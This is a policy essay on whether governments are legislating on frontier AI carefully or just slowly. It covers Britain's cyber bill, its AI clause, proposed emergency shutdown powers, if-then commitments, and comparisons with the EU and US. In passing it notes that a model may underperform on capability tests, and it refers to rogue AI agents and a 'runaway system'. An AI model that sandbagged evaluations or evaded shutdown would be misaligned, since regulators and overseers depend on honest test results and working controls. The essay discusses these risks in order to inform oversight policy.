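Governments have often acted alone before reaching an international agreement. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention that banned them. The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans nine years before the Montreal Protocol. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress required double hulls on tankers using American ports, and the International Maritime Organization adopted a similar rule for the world's fleet in 1992.

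The tanker law is the closest parallel to a British AI law, because Congress regulated foreign ships by setting a condition for entering American ports. Once shipowners had to meet that condition, a worldwide rule added less to their costs. Britain is a much smaller market and would have less influence. These cases also overstate how well national action works, since many national laws have never led to a treaty.

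Defenders of the international route reply that when countries make rules early, those rules can diverge. A company can cope with New York and California setting different deadlines for reporting incidents, but compulsory tests would be harder to combine. If ten countries each required their own two-week test, one after another, they would delay a model's release by 20 weeks, rather than the two it would take if they accepted one another's results. Governments may also become attached to the systems they have built, which would make a common standard harder to negotiate later.

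Parliament could reduce the risk of fragmentation by passing a law that accepts tests by trusted foreign institutes and lets ministers replace British standards with international ones by regulation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing bodies, is already working to make their methods comparable. Fragmentation is a much stronger reason to design a national law around a future agreement than to delay legislating until the agreement exists.

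## Telling careful deliberation from delay

Deliberation is time spent improving a decision, for example by collecting facts, hearing from the people a rule would affect or correcting its wording. Delay is time that passes without improving the decision, and most slow laws involve some of both. Two governments can each take two years over a law, even if one spends that time improving the draft and the other leaves it untouched.

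Scrutiny catches mistakes. In June 1991, after a series of attacks by dogs, the House of Commons put the Dangerous Dogs Bill through every stage in a single day. The act made courts order the destruction of banned types of dog however well they behaved, and Parliament had to give judges more discretion in 1997. Deliberation also helps win consent, because people more readily accept a rule they opposed when someone has listened to their objections. Rules with wide support tend to last longer, as the short life of President Biden's order on frontier models suggests.

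Each extra month of scrutiny brings less benefit than the last. Suppose a draft law has 20 serious faults and reviewers find a quarter of the remaining faults each month. They would find five in the first month, about one in the sixth and about 0.2 in the twelfth. If a month's wait does as much harm as one fault, the government should stop after six months, but if it does four times as much harm, the government should stop after one. A consultation that starts as careful deliberation can therefore become delay if it runs too long, and ministers who expect AI to become dangerous soon should want a short one.

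### Four signs of deliberation

Outsiders rarely know how officials are spending the time, so they have to judge from what a government says and does in public.

A government that is deliberating can say what evidence would make it act. If ministers have not decided what that evidence is, they can treat every incident as too small and every test as inconclusive, and nobody can prove them wrong. The British government could announce, for example, that it will introduce a bill if AISI finds a model that can take over a well-defended network without human help. Ministers might object that the real danger could be something they had not listed, but committing to act on the listed evidence would not stop them from acting on other evidence.

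The government should also be gathering the evidence it says it needs. Waiting has option value only if somebody learns something in the meantime. A minister who says the science is immature should be paying for research or making companies disclose what they know.

Interim powers matter because a government that postpones a law risks something terrible happening in the meantime. A temporary right to restrict a dangerous model would limit the damage. Ministers may grow comfortable with a temporary power and never write the permanent law, which is a reason to give the power an end date.

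A government that is deliberating carefully usually meets its deadlines, because officials who know what they still have to settle can estimate how long it will take. If they miss one because they discovered a difficulty, they can say what it was. If they miss several and give a different explanation each time, they were probably not working on the original problem.

### Britain, the EU and the United States

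| Sign | Britain | EU | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what would make it act | No | Mostly | No |
| Gathers the evidence | Yes, with companies' consent | Yes, but started late | Partly |
| Holds interim powers | Few | Yes, since August 2026 | Uses them without set criteria |
| Keeps its dates | Not for its AI bill | Some | Sets few |

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government promised requirements for frontier developers and announced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the rules protecting essential services from attack. Ministers said they would introduce the cyber bill in 2025. They first published a policy statement, which Ellison welcomed on behalf of the National Cyber Security Centre in *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement to strengthen regulation of critical sectors*, and they introduced the bill on 12 November 2025.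 The government could keep to a timetable once it had settled what it wanted, but ministers have missed every date they gave for the law on frontier developers.

Ministers have started to look for interim powers. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The government had already proposed a related power in August, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would let ministers order a provider of essential services to stop using, remove or modify a supplier's product if they thought the product was a risk to national security. The supplier could be abroad, and ministers could require the provider to keep the order secret. Such a power might remove a dangerous model from a power station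 while leaving it on the market.

The EU has gone furthest in specifying what would make it act. The AI Act lists criteria by which the Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk, and a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to one. The Commission also kept its August 2025 and August 2026 dates for general-purpose models, but it missed deadlines for documents that companies needed. The code of practice was due by 2 May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. The Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

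The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly for a careful reason, which was that the technical standards were not ready. But some of the postponement was delay, because the Commission could have started work on substitutes for them sooner.

The US federal government has acted most abruptly. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to take two models offline, which no British minister had the legal power to do. But Congress has set no criteria for such an order, so developers cannot tell what would lead to the next one. In October, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reported that three agencies had issued ten practices for preparing for, detecting, handling and reporting incidents in which AI agents go rogue. That was a fairly quick response to the summer's incidents, though the practices are voluntary.

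### Whether a law can be quick and careful

Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act six days after ministers introduced it in March 2020. Officials could write it quickly because they had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. Most of its temporary powers expired after two years, and MPs voted every six months on whether to keep them. Much of the deliberation therefore took place before the emergency or after the Act passed.

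Legislators have several other ways to save time, such as giving ministers an enabling power, though ministers may never use it. For example, Parliament passed a law in 2017 requiring age checks on pornography websites, but ministers repeatedly postponed the start and abandoned the scheme in October 2019.

Ministers can also use an enabling power too freely. Parliament can usually only accept or reject their regulations, and it seldom rejects them. The UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* includes a small example. It would let ministers change, by regulation, what their own reports on how the law is working must cover. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to remove that power, in response to a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines such clauses.

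A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This suits AI because it makes legislators review the rules after the technology has changed. But they may renew a law out of habit. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974. It was meant to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for more than 25 years. A useful law can also lapse by accident. An American law protecting companies that shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, when Congress failed to agree a budget, and stayed lapsed for six weeks.

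Legislators can also write a rule that applies only once AI systems can do a particular thing. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out a version for companies and governments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that users could not easily get that help from it. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can agree on the commitment now, because it imposes little until then.

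Lord Clement-Jones proposed something similar for British law in August 2026. His clause would have let AISI set standards for certain frontier systems, inspect them and order a company to suspend one that failed. AISI could have used these powers only when a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services. Ministers would have defined "frontier AI system" by regulation, using computing power, capabilities or other criteria.

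If-then rules depend on somebody noticing that a model has gained the capability that triggers them. Tests can miss this, because a model may underperform or may gain the capability later, when a user connects it to better tools. The required safeguard also has to exist. A rule about containing highly capable agents would be of little use if nobody knew how to contain them, unless it also required the developer to stop.

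### The AI clause in the cyber bill

On 19 October 2026, ministers proposed adding a clause on AI to Britain's cyber bill, which had been before Parliament for eleven months. A week earlier, Narayan had promised to consider proposals on "AI cyber and loss of control risks" with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would have to carry them out. A week was a short time to consult them all, even if officials had already started in private.

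The rest of the bill is mostly about ordinary cyber security. Companies that run essential or digital services would have to notify regulators within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter notes that this would include some incidents that had not yet disrupted a service. The maximum fine is £17 million or 4 per cent of annual turnover, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. In August, the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included AI models.

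The October clause, on AI security incidents, leaves the details to later consultation and regulations, so companies do not yet know exactly what it will require. Telecompaper reports a separate plan to limit international information-sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Japan and South Korea are outside that group.

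Smith, who opposes the clause, thinks its inspection and testing powers could reach developers through customers such as energy companies and data centres, even if the customer has only built on an open-weight model. The clause might not cover the same developer's public chatbot if no essential service depended on it. It also might not cover a research model that the developer used only internally, although some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved such models.

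Smith expected only one real chance to scrutinise the AI clause, on Monday 26 October, a week after it appeared. MPs did have a chance in November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December. But the Commons had finished its own detailed work on 16 June, when, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), it debated the remaining stages. No Commons committee had therefore examined the clause line by line.

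Ministers could point out that the later consultation will provide some of the missing scrutiny, but companies and campaigners will be commenting on regulations that Parliament can't amend. In August Lord Clement-Jones had proposed an open public consultation of at least eight weeks before ministers made regulations under the main parts of the bill, with an exception for urgent cases. Ministers would also have had to publish a response explaining how they had taken people's views into account. This would have dealt with much of Smith's complaint and added about two months.

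Other critics, including the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, think the bill would reach too few dangerous systems. The committee published its list of ten gaps in Britain's protections a month after ministers proposed the clause. Its complaint is compatible with Smith's, which is about how much ministers may decide for themselves. Parliament could answer both by covering more developers and writing tighter limits on ministers' discretion into the act.

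The clause is better than no power at all, but Parliament can't yet judge how much better, because that depends on regulations ministers haven't written. Ministers could also leave the power unused, as they did with the age checks of 2017.

### Shutting systems down in an emergency

MPs and peers had asked for stronger powers months before ministers proposed their clause. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of the AI systems in them, as a last resort. By early June it had eleven co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, along with an independent. The Commons did not add the power to the bill, and Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and the Conservative peer Baroness Harding proposed a revised version in the Lords.

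Under the peers' version, a minister could order a shutdown only with reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. Such a risk could be large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each house. If officials turned a system off themselves, its owner could ask the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation.

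The proposal would also require data centres and AI providers to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the government open and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before they could restart. Anyone who broke these rules could go to prison for up to two years.

Kelly reports that Lord Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net" against a "runaway system". They have some large gaps, besides being unable to switch off computers abroad. A minister could not use them against a model that had only shown in tests that it could help to compromise a network, because an AI system must already have done so. Closing a whole data centre could also cut off hospitals and businesses unconnected to the incident, so ministers would hesitate to use the powers unless they could isolate the dangerous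 system. The exercises are valuable partly because they would show whether ministers could do that.

Even a flawed shutdown power would have strengthened the government's case for taking longer over a wider law, because ministers could have used it if a disaster came before that law passed. Civil servants could improve the power's trigger by letting ministers act on an imminent threat, though this would increase the risk of a mistaken shutdown.

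### Causes of delay that are not reasons

Some delay is unrelated to evidence or the quality of a law. The cyber bill finished its Commons committee stage in February 2026, and UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* dates the amended text to 25 February. MPs debated the bill's remaining stages almost four months later. In between, a new parliamentary session began, and the bill was carried over, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. If ministers had drafted the AI clause during those months, MPs could have examined it in June.

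Changes of minister can have a similar effect, since each new one has to learn the subject and may want a different bill. Peter Kyle, who promised the frontier law, was technology secretary for 14 months. Andy Burnham abolished Kyle's old department ten months after Kyle left. A month later, in August 2026, the government proposed an amendment to let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, use the cyber bill's national security powers. Officials may have had other reasons for the amendment, but reorganisations often create this sort of work. A reorganisation can still be worthwhile if it speeds up later decisions.

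Lobbying is harder to judge because companies often have useful information and sometimes good arguments. In June 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. The argument was reasonable, since the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants, but OpenAI also had an obvious interest in lighter obligations. The lobbying affected the law's requirements more than its timing.

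American companies and investors have also tried to influence who makes the laws. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Such spending can slow legislation even if the targeted candidate wins, because other legislators may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

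One way to tell whether a government was persuaded or pressured is to ask what it learned before it changed its mind. When the European Commission refused companies a pause in July 2025, it already knew that the technical standards were late. Four months later, it proposed a postponement itself. The Commission may have become more pessimistic about when the standards would be ready, but that explanation would be more convincing if it had said in July how late they would have to be for it to move the date.
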